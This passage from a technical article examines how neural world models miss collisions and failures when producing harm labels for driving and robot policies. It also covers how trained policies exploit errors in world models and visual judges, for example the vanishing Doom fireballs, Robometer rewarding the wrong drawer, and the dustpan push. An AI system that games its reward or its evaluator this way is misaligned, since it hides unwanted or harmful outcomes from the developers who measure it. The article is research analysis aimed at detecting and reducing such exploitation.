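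The researchers tested two existing driving models, Vista and GEM, and one of their own, which they call the neutral world model. They built the neutral model from Stable Video Diffusion, a general image-to-video model, and trained it on routine drives and accident footage. Crashes made up 41% of the training samples. An ordinary diffusion loss weights every part of the image equally, so road and buildings dominate it. To counter this, they gave more weight to the regions that contained other road users.

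| | Vista | GEM | Neutral world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depicts the collision, starting 0.5 s before impact (100 scenes) | 9% | 12% | 86% |
| Depicts a false collision, uneventful clips from the accident collection (50 clips) | 2% | 2% | 8% |
| Depicts a false collision, routine drives from nuScenes (100 clips) | at most 1% | at most 1% | at most 1% |

The recall of Vista and GEM (the share of real collisions that they depicted) rose as the starting point moved closer to impact, but it stayed low throughout. Half a second before a crash, little else can happen, so ordinary uncertainty about the future cannot explain most of the misses.

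The researchers sorted the missed collisions into four types:

- The camera car leaves the path it was supposed to follow, for example by stopping.
- The other road user keeps pace with the car, or the scene freezes, so the gap never closes.
- The other road user changes speed or direction and gets out of the way.
- The other road user vanishes.

Departures from the commanded path were the most common type for both Vista and GEM. Together with cases where the gap never closed, they accounted for nearly two-thirds of all scenes. In one real accident, a van crossed in front of the car. In Vista's simulation the van disappeared, and in GEM's the car stopped.

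Some of these errors are easier for a labeller to catch than others. The program can estimate the camera's movement from the frames, as comma.ai does, and discard rollouts in which the car didn't follow the commanded path. An object tracker might detect a vanishing van. But a lead car that accelerates away at the right moment looks like normal traffic, and inspecting the video won't show that the real car stayed where it was.

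The comparison may have put Vista at a disadvantage. Baraldi and colleagues describe Vista as a model that takes three opening frames, from which it can learn motion, but the test gave it one image, which does not show how fast other vehicles are moving. The neutral model also had only one image, but it had trained on other videos from the same accident collection. A model could score well on the accident scenes just by learning that this kind of dashcam footage ends in a crash. The 50 uneventful clips from the same collection check for this. The neutral model's collision rate was 8% on those clips and 86% on the accidents, so it does respond to what is happening in the scene. With only 50 clips, though, its true false-collision rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 19%.

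It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the accident footage and how much from the extra weight on other road users. The researchers tested the weighting separately only for how well generated vehicles and pedestrians follow user-specified positions. Vista and GEM date from 2024 and 2025, and the test did not include the Waymo World Model or GAIA-3, which may do better.

### When the world model chooses the plan

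*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* also tested whether more accurate depictions lead to better decisions. As in the Video2Reward test, the researchers used NAVSIM scenes in which only one of two driving policies proposed a successful plan, this time 200 of them. A world model generated a video for each plan. An object detector found the other road users, and a geometric rule estimated how close the car came to them. A gap of half a metre or less at least halved the plan's score, and the sooner it occurred, the larger the cut. Appropriate progress and smooth driving raised the score.

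Plans chosen using Vista's videos averaged 0.637 on NAVSIM's driving score. Those chosen using the neutral model's videos averaged 0.783, and always choosing the better plan would have given 0.959. These averages imply that the neutral model led to the right choice in roughly four scenes out of five, and Vista in roughly three out of five. Both comparisons used the same detector and the same rule, so the difference comes mainly from the content of the videos.

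In a second test, the researchers ran six trials in which they pulled a pedestrian dummy on a wheeled cart across the path of a research van. In some trials the dummy emerged from behind a parked vehicle. A safety operator drove the van, reaching about 2 to 4 metres per second. From each trial the researchers picked five moments before the dummy began to cross and five while the operator was braking for it. At each moment the world model compared braking with driving on, and the researchers counted the operator's choice as correct.

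Before the crossing, Vista led to the correct choice at all 30 moments and the neutral model at 27. The neutral model's three errors were braking slightly early, at the last moment before the dummy moved. During the crossing, the neutral model led to braking at all 30 moments, and Vista at only 9. In one of Vista's videos, the van kept moving but the dummy stayed at about the same distance, so driving on looked harmless. Neither model had trained on footage from these trials. Six slow trials with a dummy are a small sample, and the ten moments from each trial are not independent, but the difference during the crossing is large.

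The neutral model takes about 23 seconds to generate one short video on a single graphics processor. That is far too slow for a moving car, but labelling doesn't have to happen in real time. At that speed, 10,000 rollouts would take 64 hours.

### A perfect reader and 10,000 scenes

Suppose a developer generates one rollout for each of 10,000 scenes, and 100 of those scenes are really heading for a collision. A perfect reader labels the videos, so L = D throughout. The table combines the recall of Vista and the neutral model with false-collision rates of 1% and 8%:

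| Recall | False-collision rate | Correct harm labels | False harm labels | Share of harm labels that are correct | Real collisions labelled safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 1% | 9 | 99 | 8.3% | 91 |
| 9% | 8% | 9 | 792 | 1.1% | 91 |
| 86% | 1% | 86 | 99 | 46.5% | 14 |
| 86% | 8% | 86 | 792 | 9.8% | 14 |

Even in the best case, more than half of the harm labels are wrong, because there are 9,900 safe scenes in which the world model can wrongly predict a collision.

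Checking the overall rate of harm labels or their overall accuracy would miss the problem. With 9% recall and 1% false collisions, the dataset contains 108 harm labels, close to the true total of 100 collisions. A developer who compared this rate with accident statistics would be reassured, although 99 of the 108 labels are attached to the wrong scenes. This dataset is also more accurate overall than one with 86% recall and 8% false collisions, with 1.9% of all labels wrong compared with 8.1%. A world model that never depicted a collision would have the highest accuracy of the three, with 1% wrong.

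What a harm reporter learns depends on whether the errors follow a pattern. Suppose first that they are random, and that the reporter can tell from the image which scenes are heading for a collision. Training pushes its output towards the share of harm labels among similar scenes:

| Recall / false-collision rate | Output for scenes heading for a collision | Output for safe scenes |
|---|---|---|
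| 9% / 1% | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 9% / 8% | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| 86% / 1% | 0.86 | 0.01 |
| 86% / 8% | 0.86 | 0.08 |

The right outputs would be 1 for the dangerous scenes and 0 for the safe ones. A reporter trained at 86% recall and 8% false collisions would still be useful, although nine in ten of its harm labels were wrong, because a car that braked whenever the output passed 0.5 would brake in the right scenes. The output of a reporter trained at 9% recall and 1% false collisions would never reach 0.5, but it would still be higher for the dangerous scenes than for the safe ones, so a developer with some real outcomes could correct the scale.

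The errors of Vista and GEM probably follow patterns. If a world model always makes crossing vans disappear, every crossing van gets the label "safe", the reporter learns an output near 0 for them, and no choice of threshold will restore the warning. In the most common type of missed collision, the developer asks what happens if the car keeps going, but the video shows the car stopping, so the dataset records that keeping going was safe. This error is especially damaging because the developer trained the reporter to compare plans, and it learns to give stopping and keeping going the same low risk.

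Testing the reporter on more labels from the same world model would not reveal any of this, because the test labels would contain the same errors.

### Counting wrong labels against a simulator's record

An explicit-state simulator can supply the true outcome for comparison. In *DreamTrue*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran four robot policies on three two-armed tasks in the simulator RoboTwin 2.0: hitting a block with a hammer, handing over a block, and placing a pair of shoes. They recorded 240 attempts, of which 96 succeeded and 144 failed. They then gave two world models the opening images and full action sequence from each attempt. People who did not know which model or policy they were watching decided by majority vote whether each generated video showed a success.

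| | Ctrl-World | DreamTrue |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures labelled as successes (of 144) | 26 | 12 |
| Real successes labelled as failures (of 96) | 13 | 11 |
| Labels that match the simulator | 83.8% | 90.4% |
| Error in the overall success rate | +5.4 points | +0.4 points |

People watching Ctrl-World's videos missed 18% of the failures, and people watching DreamTrue's missed 8%. These percentages include both errors in the videos and mistakes people made in judging them. Ctrl-World's errors lean towards success, as survivorship bias would predict. DreamTrue's overall success rate is almost exactly right, but only because 12 errors in one direction nearly cancel 11 in the other.

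DreamTrue's training partly explains the difference and also points to a limit. Li and colleagues changed the endpoints of recorded robot movements to produce new actions, many of which would miss their target, and had the model generate the results. Because no recording showed what would really have happened, they trained a vision-language model on human annotations to spot visible defects, such as an object rising after the gripper has missed it, and used its scores as a reward. On a separate set of altered actions, the share of videos with a defective interaction fell from 48% to 6%.

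A reward for avoiding visible defects trains a world model to avoid impossible outcomes, but it cannot correct a possible outcome that is wrong, such as a firm grip on a cup that would have slipped. Li and colleagues acknowledge that when the view is blocked or limited, their method may reward interactions that look plausible but are physically incorrect. DreamTrue's training data also included RoboTwin recordings, which may have helped it in this comparison.

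### "Physics engines are wrong too"

Explicit-state simulators have inherited errors too. A car travelling at 8 metres per second stops in 4.6 metres if it brakes at 7 metres per second squared, but needs 6.4 metres on a wet road that allows only 5 metres per second squared. If a CARLA scene assumes the dry road, the car stops short of a pedestrian 5.5 metres ahead and the simulator correctly records no collision, although a real car on the wet road would have hit the pedestrian.

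Road friction is a number in a physics engine, so a developer can measure it, correct it and recompute every label, or run each scene at several values to see which labels change. A neural world model has no such number to correct. The engine's contact rule also works the same way in a crash as in a parking manoeuvre, because nobody fitted it to recordings that mostly ended safely. An engine can still be biased towards safe outcomes, for instance if its scripted pedestrians always look before they cross, but a developer can change the script.

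An engine can also produce failures on demand. Qu and colleagues ran poorly trained drivers and scripted disturbances in simulation until each run ended in a collision or a recovery, then trained a collision predictor on the recorded outcomes. They tested it only in the simulators CARLA and MetaDrive, so the results do not show how closely those collisions resemble real ones.

Some evidence suggests that training on simulated failures helps a world model predict real ones. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Happy Path*, trained the robot world model Cosmos3 Nano partly on simulated grasps that missed, slipped or closed too early. Its predictions for 300 real failures then matched the recorded video slightly better, by 0.68 decibels on a standard measure of pixel similarity. However, pixel similarity is a poor measure of whether an object moved correctly.

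The objection has more force for human behaviour. A neural world model trained on millions of minutes of driving may predict how people walk and drive better than any script. But it could easily depict the right outcome more often than CARLA on average and still be much worse in the rare scenes that end in a collision, which are the scenes harm labels are meant to identify.

### "Better world models will remove the problem"

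The other objection is that these are the faults of early models. The neutral world model is evidence for this, since its recall is 86%, compared with 9%, and it took only 187 hours to train on eight graphics processors. How far the objection holds depends on what counts as a better model.

Larger models do not reliably do better. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, evaluated 12 configurations of robot world models. They define optimism bias as the probability that a model depicts success when the given action would really fail:

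OB = P(rollout depicts success | the real attempt fails)

If failure counts as the harm, OB is the rate at which the world model omits real harms. The benchmark reports the complement, 1 − OB, as "failure preservation". For the robot model DreamDojo, failure preservation fell from 48.7% to 12.8% as the model grew from 2 billion to 14 billion parameters. Its completion rate on ordinary tasks rose only from 14% to 18%, so the larger model was not simply better at depicting success in general.

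More training on successful demonstrations can also make a world model worse at preserving failures. It raised the smaller DreamDojo's task completion from 14% to 92% but lowered its failure preservation from 48.7% to 23.1%. Vision-language models produced these scores, which Yang and colleagues report matched human judgments more than 85% of the time. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the drop in failure preservation is too large to dismiss.

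Jain and Wu compared generated motion with a simulator's and found that better-looking video is not a reliable guide to accurate motion. Zhao and colleagues found that five pretrained robot world models predicted the motion of objects at most 10.4% better than a baseline that repeats the first frame, and two did worse than the baseline. Cosmos3 Nano predicted the gripper's path 38% better than the baseline but the object's path only 3% better, which suggests it had learned how the robot moves much better than how the robot affects objects.

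Training with simulated failures, and with extra weight on the objects and points of contact, cut Cosmos3 Nano's object error by 28%. It also cut by 43% the model's error in predicting how the results of two different actions diverge, which is closer to what a harm label requires. But the same method raised DreamDojo's object error by 21%.

Training on failures can also make a model pessimistic without making it better at telling failures from successes. When Xu and colleagues trained Cosmos Policy on altered actions that had failed or succeeded in the simulator, the share of failures it scored as successes fell from 80% to 30%, while the share of successes it scored as failures rose from 31% to 38%. Overall, it separated the two much better. In another group of tasks, however, it scored only 2.5% of failures as successes but 99% of successes as failures.

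Better world models will therefore reduce inherited error if developers give them enough real or accurately simulated failures. Developers must then show that the error is low enough, and this becomes harder as harm becomes rarer. For half of the harm labels to be correct, the false-collision rate can be no higher than

recall × (share of scenes heading for a collision) / (share of safe scenes)

At 86% recall, the limit on false collisions is 0.87% if one scene in 100 is dangerous, and 0.0086% if one in 10,000 is. To be 95% confident that a model meets the lower limit, a developer would have to check about 35,000 safe rollouts and find no false collisions. Recall is harder to check because every test scene must come from a recording of the moments before a real collision.

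## What happens when a policy is optimised against these labels

A developer measures the labels' error rate on one set of rollouts, but using the labels as a reward to train a policy changes the rollouts. Training makes behaviour with good labels more common, including behaviour mistakenly labelled good, so the error rate measured beforehand can be far too low.

Suppose a car has to turn past a cyclist. One in 100 possible plans cuts the corner and clips the cyclist but still gets the label "no harm". Cutting the corner saves time, so these plans score higher than all the others. A planner that tries a single plan has a 1% chance of picking one of them. A planner that takes the best of 100 picks one whenever the 100 include at least one, and the probability of that is

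1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%

The labels are as accurate as before. Training a policy has a similar effect to choosing among many plans, because the policy learns to repeat whatever scored well.

False alarms mostly make a policy too cautious. If the labels mark collisions that would not occur, the policy learns to avoid the manoeuvre that was marked, and the mistake soon disappears from the data. Missed harms accumulate instead. GroundedDream's classifier labelled 24 of 224 failed attempts as successes, and a policy trained against it could learn to produce more attempts like those 24.

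### Exploiting the world model or the judge

A policy can profit from errors in two places:

- **The world model.** The policy reaches situations that the world model depicts wrongly. The real car would hit the cyclist (Y = 1) but the video shows a near miss (D = 0), so the label has an inherited error.
- **The judge.** The video shows the collision (D = 1), but the judge scores it as safe (L = 0).

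A person who reviews the highest-scoring videos can catch a policy that exploits the judge, but not one that exploits the world model if the videos look plausible.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a formal definition. Let J(π) be the average total reward of policy π in reality and Ĵ(π) its average total reward in the world model. The world model is exploitable if there are two policies for which

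J(π) > J(π′) but Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π)

so that a developer who trusts the world model would choose the worse policy. If the reward function is wrong instead of the world model, the same reversal is called reward hacking. For worlds with finitely many states and actions, the paper proves that exploitation is essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large. The exceptions are world models that rank every policy correctly or give every policy the same value.

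The theorem does not show how much worse the chosen policy is, or whether training would find it. The paper also derives a horizon within which a weaker form of exploitation cannot occur, which favours short rollouts. Wang and colleagues similarly distinguish between ranking policies in a learned simulator, which may be useful, and optimising them there, which may be unsafe. The accurate ranking of eight policies in Veo (Robotics) therefore doesn't show what would happen to a policy trained inside it.

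### Fireballs that never form

In *World Models* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber reported an early case of a policy exploiting a world model. They used a scenario from the video game Doom in which the player has to dodge fireballs shot by monsters across a room. They recorded 10,000 episodes of an agent moving at random and trained a world model to predict the next latent and whether the agent would die in the next frame, so the world model produced its own harm label. A controller with about 1,000 parameters then learned to survive, training entirely inside the world model. Its score was the number of time steps it stayed alive, up to 2,100.

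In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that kept the monsters from shooting in some rollouts. When a fireball started to form, the controller could make it vanish by moving in a certain way. No fireball hit the agent in these rollouts, so "alive" was the correct label for what they showed. In the real game, the monsters would have kept shooting. The controller also received the world model's hidden state, which made such tricks easier to find.

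Ha and Schmidhuber made exploitation harder by adding randomness. A setting called the temperature controls how widely the world model samples the next latent. They trained a controller at each temperature and tested it 100 times in the real game, where a random agent survived 210 steps on average:

| Temperature | Steps survived in the world model | Steps survived in the real game |
|---|---|---|
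| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

In the first row, at a temperature of 0.10, the monsters in the world model never shoot, whatever the agent does. Every rollout contains this error, so the controller did not have to search for it. The row is therefore weaker evidence of exploitation than the vanishing fireballs. At higher temperatures, a trick that works in one rollout may fail in the next, so the controller gains more from learning to dodge. But the best temperature could only be identified from scores in the real game, and a developer of driving software cannot choose a setting by counting real collisions.

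Robot policies trained in video models have the same problem. *WoVR* (2026) explains that errors build up over a long rollout and can end in a false success, which the policy is then trained to repeat. It starts rollouts close to the decisive moments of a task so that errors have less time to build up. *HaWMPO* (2026) instead discounts unreliable parts of a rollout.

### The cost of replacing simulator state with a visual judge

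An experiment can isolate exploitation of the judge only if its video shows the outcome accurately. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used video from the physics engine MuJoCo. The researchers trained some copies of a robot policy on a visual judge's score and others on the simulator's stored state, then used the stored state to check what every trained policy did. The difference between the two kinds of training measures how much worse training works without privileged state.

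The robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm, with the upper drawer already partly open. The researchers counted a "wrong-object failure" if the robot failed the task and pulled the upper drawer out by more than another 20 mm. The main judge was Robometer, a general-purpose network that estimates the probability of success from the instruction and eight frames. Each training run used 5,040 attempts. The researchers tested the policies on 512 fixed starting conditions, where the original policy had succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%.

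| Training reward | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-object failures (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B, another visual judge | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator state | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Success and wrong-object failures both rose in all five Robometer runs. After three more runs with each reward, the Robometer policies had a wrong-object failure rate 8.3 points higher than the policies trained on simulator state, and a success rate 4.5 points lower. Opening the wrong drawer is an unwanted outcome that looks like success on video, and a missed harm would affect training in the same way. The experiment didn't measure harm itself, since opening the wrong drawer harms nobody.

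The effect also appeared on a physical robot, a Franka Research 3 arm. The researchers built a matching cabinet and ran the policies without further training, with 120 trials per condition. The original policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials, the Robometer policies in 24.2% and the state-trained policies in 10.0%. The 14.2-point gap between the Robometer and state-trained policies has a 95% interval of about 4 to 25 points, so its size is uncertain, but its direction matches the simulation.

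Two common checks would have missed the problem. One is whether success rises during training, and it did. The other is whether the judge separates successes from failures. Robometer's AUC for this was 0.85, which looks good. But the AUC is an average over two kinds of failure:

AUC = λ · AUC(success against wrong drawer) + (1 − λ) · AUC(success against other failures)

Here λ is the share of failures in which the robot opened the wrong drawer. With 72 such failures among 424, λ is 0.17, and the calculation is

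0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.85

Robometer was barely better than chance at telling the right drawer from the wrong one. The many attempts that achieved almost nothing hid this weakness because they were easy to recognise. When the researchers kept the same frames but changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that had opened the middle one. It recognised drawer opening but did not connect the instruction to a particular drawer.

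### Why both outcomes became more common

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula for optimisation that penalises change. Let π₀(ρ) be the probability that the old policy produces rollout ρ, and r(ρ) the reward that the judge gives it. Training looks for a new policy π that maximises

average reward under π − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the new policy's behaviour differs from the old policy's. It is the average of log(π(ρ)/π₀(ρ)) over the new policy's rollouts. Increasing β keeps the new policy closer to the old one and so weakens the optimisation.

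At the optimum, moving a little probability from one rollout to another gains nothing. The quantity r(ρ) − β log(π(ρ)/π₀(ρ)) must therefore be the same for every rollout, which gives

π(ρ) = π₀(ρ) · exp(r(ρ)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The new policy consists of the old policy's behaviour, reweighted by exp(reward/β).

When β is large, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β. An outcome then becomes more common exactly when its average reward is higher than the average over all rollouts, even if success scores higher.

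The drawer task provides numbers for an example. Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes and 0.61 for wrong-object failures. The overall average of 0.32 implies about 0.18 for the other failures. If every rollout received the average score for its outcome, then with β = 0.5 the calculation would be:

- Success: 17.2 × exp(0.64/0.5) = 61.9
- Wrong drawer: 14.1 × exp(0.61/0.5) = 47.8
- Other failure: 68.7 × exp(0.18/0.5) = 98.5

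Dividing each number by the total of 208 gives 30% successes, 23% wrong-object failures and 47% other failures. The real policies ended with about 27% successes and 25% wrong-object failures. The value of β is only illustrative, but the example shows that the new wrong-object failures come from the large group of low-scoring failures, which shrinks as both higher-scoring outcomes grow.

The next table repeats the calculation for smaller values of β. It also shows what would happen if the wrong drawer scored 0.70, slightly more than success:

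| Score for the wrong drawer | Outcome | Before training | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.61 | Success | 17% | 30% | 61% | 85% |
| 0.61 | Wrong drawer | 14% | 23% | 37% | 15% |
| 0.70 | Success | 17% | 28% | 39% | 6% |
| 0.70 | Wrong drawer | 14% | 26% | 59% | 94% |

The two cases look almost the same under weak optimisation, but under strong optimisation a difference of a few hundredths in the score determines which outcome dominates. A success rate that rises early in training therefore may not keep rising.

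Luo and colleagues observed such a takeover in a restricted version of the experiment, where training only chose among 24 fixed noise patterns for a frozen policy. In one run, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 of 64 attempts and successes fell from 12 to 4. Training with the same procedure on simulator state ended with 54 successes and one wrong-object failure.

### Predicting the exploit before training

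The formula uses only the original policy's rollouts and their scores, so it can be used to make predictions before training starts. The researchers tested this on a task in which the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a second cube nearby as a decoy. The original policy mostly picked a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy competed directly with stacking the right cube, and the relevant comparison was between the two outcomes' scores.

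When the decoy was nearly the same red as the target cube, Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made from one of the two positions, whichever cube was there. The formula therefore predicted that training would favour the decoy only when it was in that position. In that arrangement, Robometer training raised decoy stacks from 20% to 69% of attempts, while training on simulator state eliminated them. When the two cubes swapped places, Robometer training reduced decoy stacks from 18% to zero. It also eliminated decoy stacks in a third arrangement, with a mix of near-red and blue decoys, where the formula had again predicted no increase.

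The same judge can therefore help or harm a policy depending on where two cubes stand, and a developer could not tell which from its average accuracy. The researchers turned the formula into a check that needs at most 512 attempts. A developer runs the old policy, labels the outcomes, and tests whether the unwanted outcome scores higher than the outcomes it could replace. The check was right in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of those predictions before training.

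To work for harm labels, the check needs correct outcomes for the old policy's rollouts. In a neural world model, a person would have to supply these by watching the video, and their labels could expose an exploitable judge but not an exploitable world model. The harm must also occur in the sample. If it occurs once in 10,000 rollouts, a sample of 512 has a 5% chance of containing it. Training can also produce behaviour that the old policy never showed, and the check cannot predict this because its formula only reweights old behaviour.

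### A repair that needs the missing state

Wrong-object failures scored well because the video showed a drawer opening. The researchers removed this evidence from the frames that Robometer received. After each attempt, they copied the simulator state, returned every object not named in the instruction to its starting position, and rendered the frames again. Attempts that had opened the upper drawer now showed it in its starting position, and their average score fell from 0.61 to 0.19.

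Policies trained on these scores did about as well as those trained on simulator state. On the drawer task, success rose by 14.1 points, and wrong-object failures also rose, by 1.9 points. In the cube arrangement where Robometer training had made results worse, decoy stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the physical robot, the repaired policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials. Re-rendering the frames without moving anything back did not help.

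The repair needs no outcome labels, but it needs a renderer with a record of every object, which a neural world model lacks. Developers can therefore use it only where they still have the state whose loss caused the problem. It can still be useful when that state exists but success is hard to write as a rule.

It would also be a poor way to produce harm labels. If the robot opened the correct drawer but knocked over a glass on the way, the new frames would show the glass still standing. A simpler rule, which gave no reward whenever an unnamed object moved, did not work either. The original policy succeeded in 88 of 512 attempts, but in 85 of those successes another drawer moved by more than a millimetre. Training on this rule cut successes to 25 of 512. A harm rule needs to distinguish a nudge from damage, for example by setting a threshold on the impulse.

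### Retraining the world model on the policy's own mistakes

A policy trained in a neural world model can exploit errors in the generated video as well as errors in the judge. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) points out that a fixed simulator fails most often in states that a changed policy visits. A developer can respond by collecting real outcomes from the changed policy and training the world model on them.

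Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *World-VLA-Loop*, built such a loop for a robot arm:

1. They collected about 50 successes and 50 near misses per task, such as a gripper closing just beside a cup.
2. They trained a video world model on these recordings, with an added output that predicts success from the latent.
3. The policy practised inside the world model. Training compared rollouts in groups of eight and reinforced those that scored above their group's average.
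4. They ran the new policy on the real robot and added its successes and near misses to the recordings.
5. They retrained the world model on the larger collection and trained the policy again, starting from its original version.

On real-robot recordings, the generated video showed the correct outcome 90% of the time with the near misses and 54% without them.

After the first round, the policy had learned to exploit the world model. When told to push a cube into a dustpan, it moved in front of the cube, because the world model predicted the result of that movement inaccurately. The paper calls this reward hacking, but the error was in the world model's prediction. After retraining on the policy's real attempts, the world model predicted such movements better, and the next policy pushed more precisely. The paper shows this with example videos and does not count how often the exploit occurred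 before and after retraining.

It does report success on the real robot, from 30 trials per task:

| Task | Original policy | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the cup on a plate | 13.3% | 36.7% | 50.0% |
| Push the cube into the dustpan | 26.7% | 40.0% | 53.3% |

Both rounds started from the same original policy, so longer training doesn't explain the second gain. But that gain was four more successes in 30 trials on each task, which could be chance. The overall improvement is more convincing. Liu and colleagues measured only task success, and the drawer experiment shows that an unmeasured, unwanted outcome can rise along with success.

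A more basic difficulty with using the loop for harm is that the world model learns which movements fail from the real robot's failures. A robot can miss a cube many times without doing much damage, but a developer cannot let a car hit pedestrians to correct its simulator. The developer would need staged trials, such as those with the pedestrian dummy, or a physics engine for the dangerous part of the data.

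### Prophet's imagined failures

A world model that depicts failures correctly would let a policy learn from them without anyone staging them. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) present this as a main advantage of their world model, Prophet, in *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying*. They trained Prophet on a large mixture of robot recordings and then adapted it to each new setting. For the real-robot tasks, a vision-language model judged the rollouts from 20 frames by majority vote over five answers.

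Prophet generated failures, such as a gripper stopping short of its target, even when the recordings used to adapt it contained only successful attempts. This is encouraging because other world models often turn failures into successes. But Zhang and colleagues show these failures only as examples. They do not report how often Prophet depicts a failure when the same actions really fail, so a developer cannot tell whether the generated failures occur in the right situations.

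The policies improved in two tests, though neither test measured harm. On a real robot, the success rates of three policies, averaged over four tasks, rose by 24.6, 30.0 and 27.5 percentage points. In a separate simulated test, later rounds of practice started from scenes in which the policy had scored badly, and success at putting a carrot on a plate rose from 29.2% to 54.2% over three rounds. This method changes where practice starts and, unlike the loop in World-VLA-Loop, leaves the world model unchanged.

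One of the improvements came from reweighting behaviour the policy already had. In the demonstrations for one task, the gripper always grasped a bowl from the left. The original policy very occasionally tried the right side, and the judge rewarded it when this worked. Training made grasping from the right the policy's usual method. The same process would strengthen a rare dangerous shortcut if the judge rewarded it.

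During data collection, the robot's operators sometimes adjusted an object by hand, and Prophet's rollouts sometimes show objects shifting in a similar way. Zhang and colleagues see this as a sign of how faithfully Prophet learned from the recordings. But a policy could come to rely on these shifts as another such shortcut, and it would then fail on a robot working alone, with nobody to move the object.

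They also describe a way to make a judge less dependent on the world model's errors. They ran identical actions in a physics simulator and in Prophet, then trained the judge to predict the simulator's outcome from Prophet's video. If Prophet regularly shows a firm grip where the simulator records a slip, the judge can learn to treat that kind of video as unreliable. The resulting rewards were still noisy, and the method requires a simulator that can reproduce the task.

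### Why a harm reporter fails differently from a policy

A harm reporter reproduces the errors in its labels, but training it does not change which rollouts are in the dataset. If 1% of the rollouts show a car cutting a corner and clipping a cyclist but are labelled "no harm", the reporter learns to classify that turn as safe and is wrong in about 1% of cases. A policy trained on the same labels is rewarded for making that turn, so it may come to make it most of the time.

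The reporter loses this advantage if a developer uses its output to choose plans. If a planner picks the quickest of 100 plans that the reporter labels safe, it will pick the harmful turn whenever that turn is among them, which again happens 63% of the time.

Even a reporter that only monitors the car can become much less reliable when the policy changes. Suppose training raises the share of drives with the harmful turn from 1% to 40%. The reporter's weights and its score on the old test set stay the same, but it now misses a collision in 40 of every 100 drives instead of one. This shift is likely if the policy and the reporter learned from the same world model, because the reporter is wrong about the same turns that the policy was rewarded for making. A developer therefore has to retest the reporter on the trained policy's behaviour, using outcomes that come from neither the world model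 nor its judge.

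## Keeping an explicit state and letting the network draw it

A hybrid simulator avoids having to read harm out of generated video or latents. Like CARLA, it keeps a record of objects and their positions, and it uses a neural network only to produce the camera images. One step of a driving simulation works like this:

1. A traffic or physics model updates the state, s′ = T(s, a), where *a* is the car's action.
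2. A program projects the new state into each camera's view as a layout *m* of lines and boxes.
3. A neural network turns the layout into a realistic image, o = G(m, earlier frames).
4. A separate program computes the harm label from the state, L = h(s′).

As in CARLA, the label covers impacts that no camera shows, and a developer can restore a saved state to try a different action.

Keeping an explicit state also makes the network's task easier. In *BoschDreams-7V*, Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026) describe a hybrid simulator from Bosch that draws seven camera views of one stored scene. They argue that a network tends to lose vehicles and distort lanes when it has to work out how everyone moves as well as how the street looks.

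### What OmniDreams keeps in its loop

OmniDreams is a driving video model that NVIDIA adapted from its general-purpose model Cosmos, using about 21,000 hours of driving. Basant, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *NVIDIA OmniDreams*, connected it to AlpaSim, an open-source driving simulator that holds the state. The two exchange the following information about the scene:

- the position and orientation of the car that the policy drives;
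- a 3D box for each vehicle, pedestrian and other vulnerable road user, with its path over time;
- a map of lane lines, road edges, stop lines, crossings, poles, traffic lights and signs.

The policy outputs a path, and AlpaSim moves the car along it. A program then draws the map and boxes as coloured lines and blocks from the camera's viewpoint. OmniDreams turns this drawing into video, guided by a text prompt and the frames it has already generated. The Waymo World Model's layout control works similarly.

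Harm labels come from the bounding boxes. NVIDIA's *AlpaSim. E2E Closed Loop Challenge* gives competitors the box that the evaluation uses as their car's footprint, so a program can apply the overlap rule much as it would in CARLA.

Three features of this set-up affect what the labels mean. First, other road users usually follow paths fixed in advance, often from a recorded drive, and a car that replays a recording doesn't brake when the policy does. When Basant and colleagues tested NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 policy in AlpaSim, 6.9% of drives ended in a collision, most of them rear-end collisions (5.3% of all drives). Replayed traffic would produce this pattern, although the policy may also have braked too abruptly.

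Second, OmniDreams generates video in blocks. The four-camera version produces 16 frames at a time, covering a little over half a second, and the policy cannot change its path during a block. A car at 8 metres per second travels 4.3 metres in that time. If a pedestrian steps out just after a block begins, the state may record a collision that the policy could have avoided had it been able to react sooner.

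Third, the evaluation counts a collision only if the car is within 4 metres of its recorded path. This keeps the comparison close to real data, but it would be a poor rule for harm labels. If a policy swerved 5 metres off the path and hit somebody, the collision would not be counted. A developer should mark such a rollout "unknown" instead of "safe".

Some evidence suggests that the evaluation still works when the renderer is replaced. Basant and colleagues ran four policies in 501 scenes, once with images from OmniDreams and once with images from NuRec, NVIDIA's simulator built on 3D reconstructions. The traffic and physics were the same both times, and the policies ranked in the same order. However, three of the four were versions of Alpamayo 1.5 with four, two and one cameras, so the order was probably not hard to get right.

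### World Engine and its movable cars

*World Engine* (2026) describes a hybrid simulator in which other traffic can react. It also trains a driving policy on rewards computed from the state, which include a penalty for collisions. The method has four stages:

1. The researchers train a policy to copy human driving, then run it on recorded scenes in a simple simulator of boxes and maps. They keep the scenes in which it hits something or leaves the road.
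2. They reconstruct each of these scenes with 3D Gaussian splatting. The static street and each moving object get separate sets of coloured blobs, so a program can move a car or pedestrian and render the scene again.
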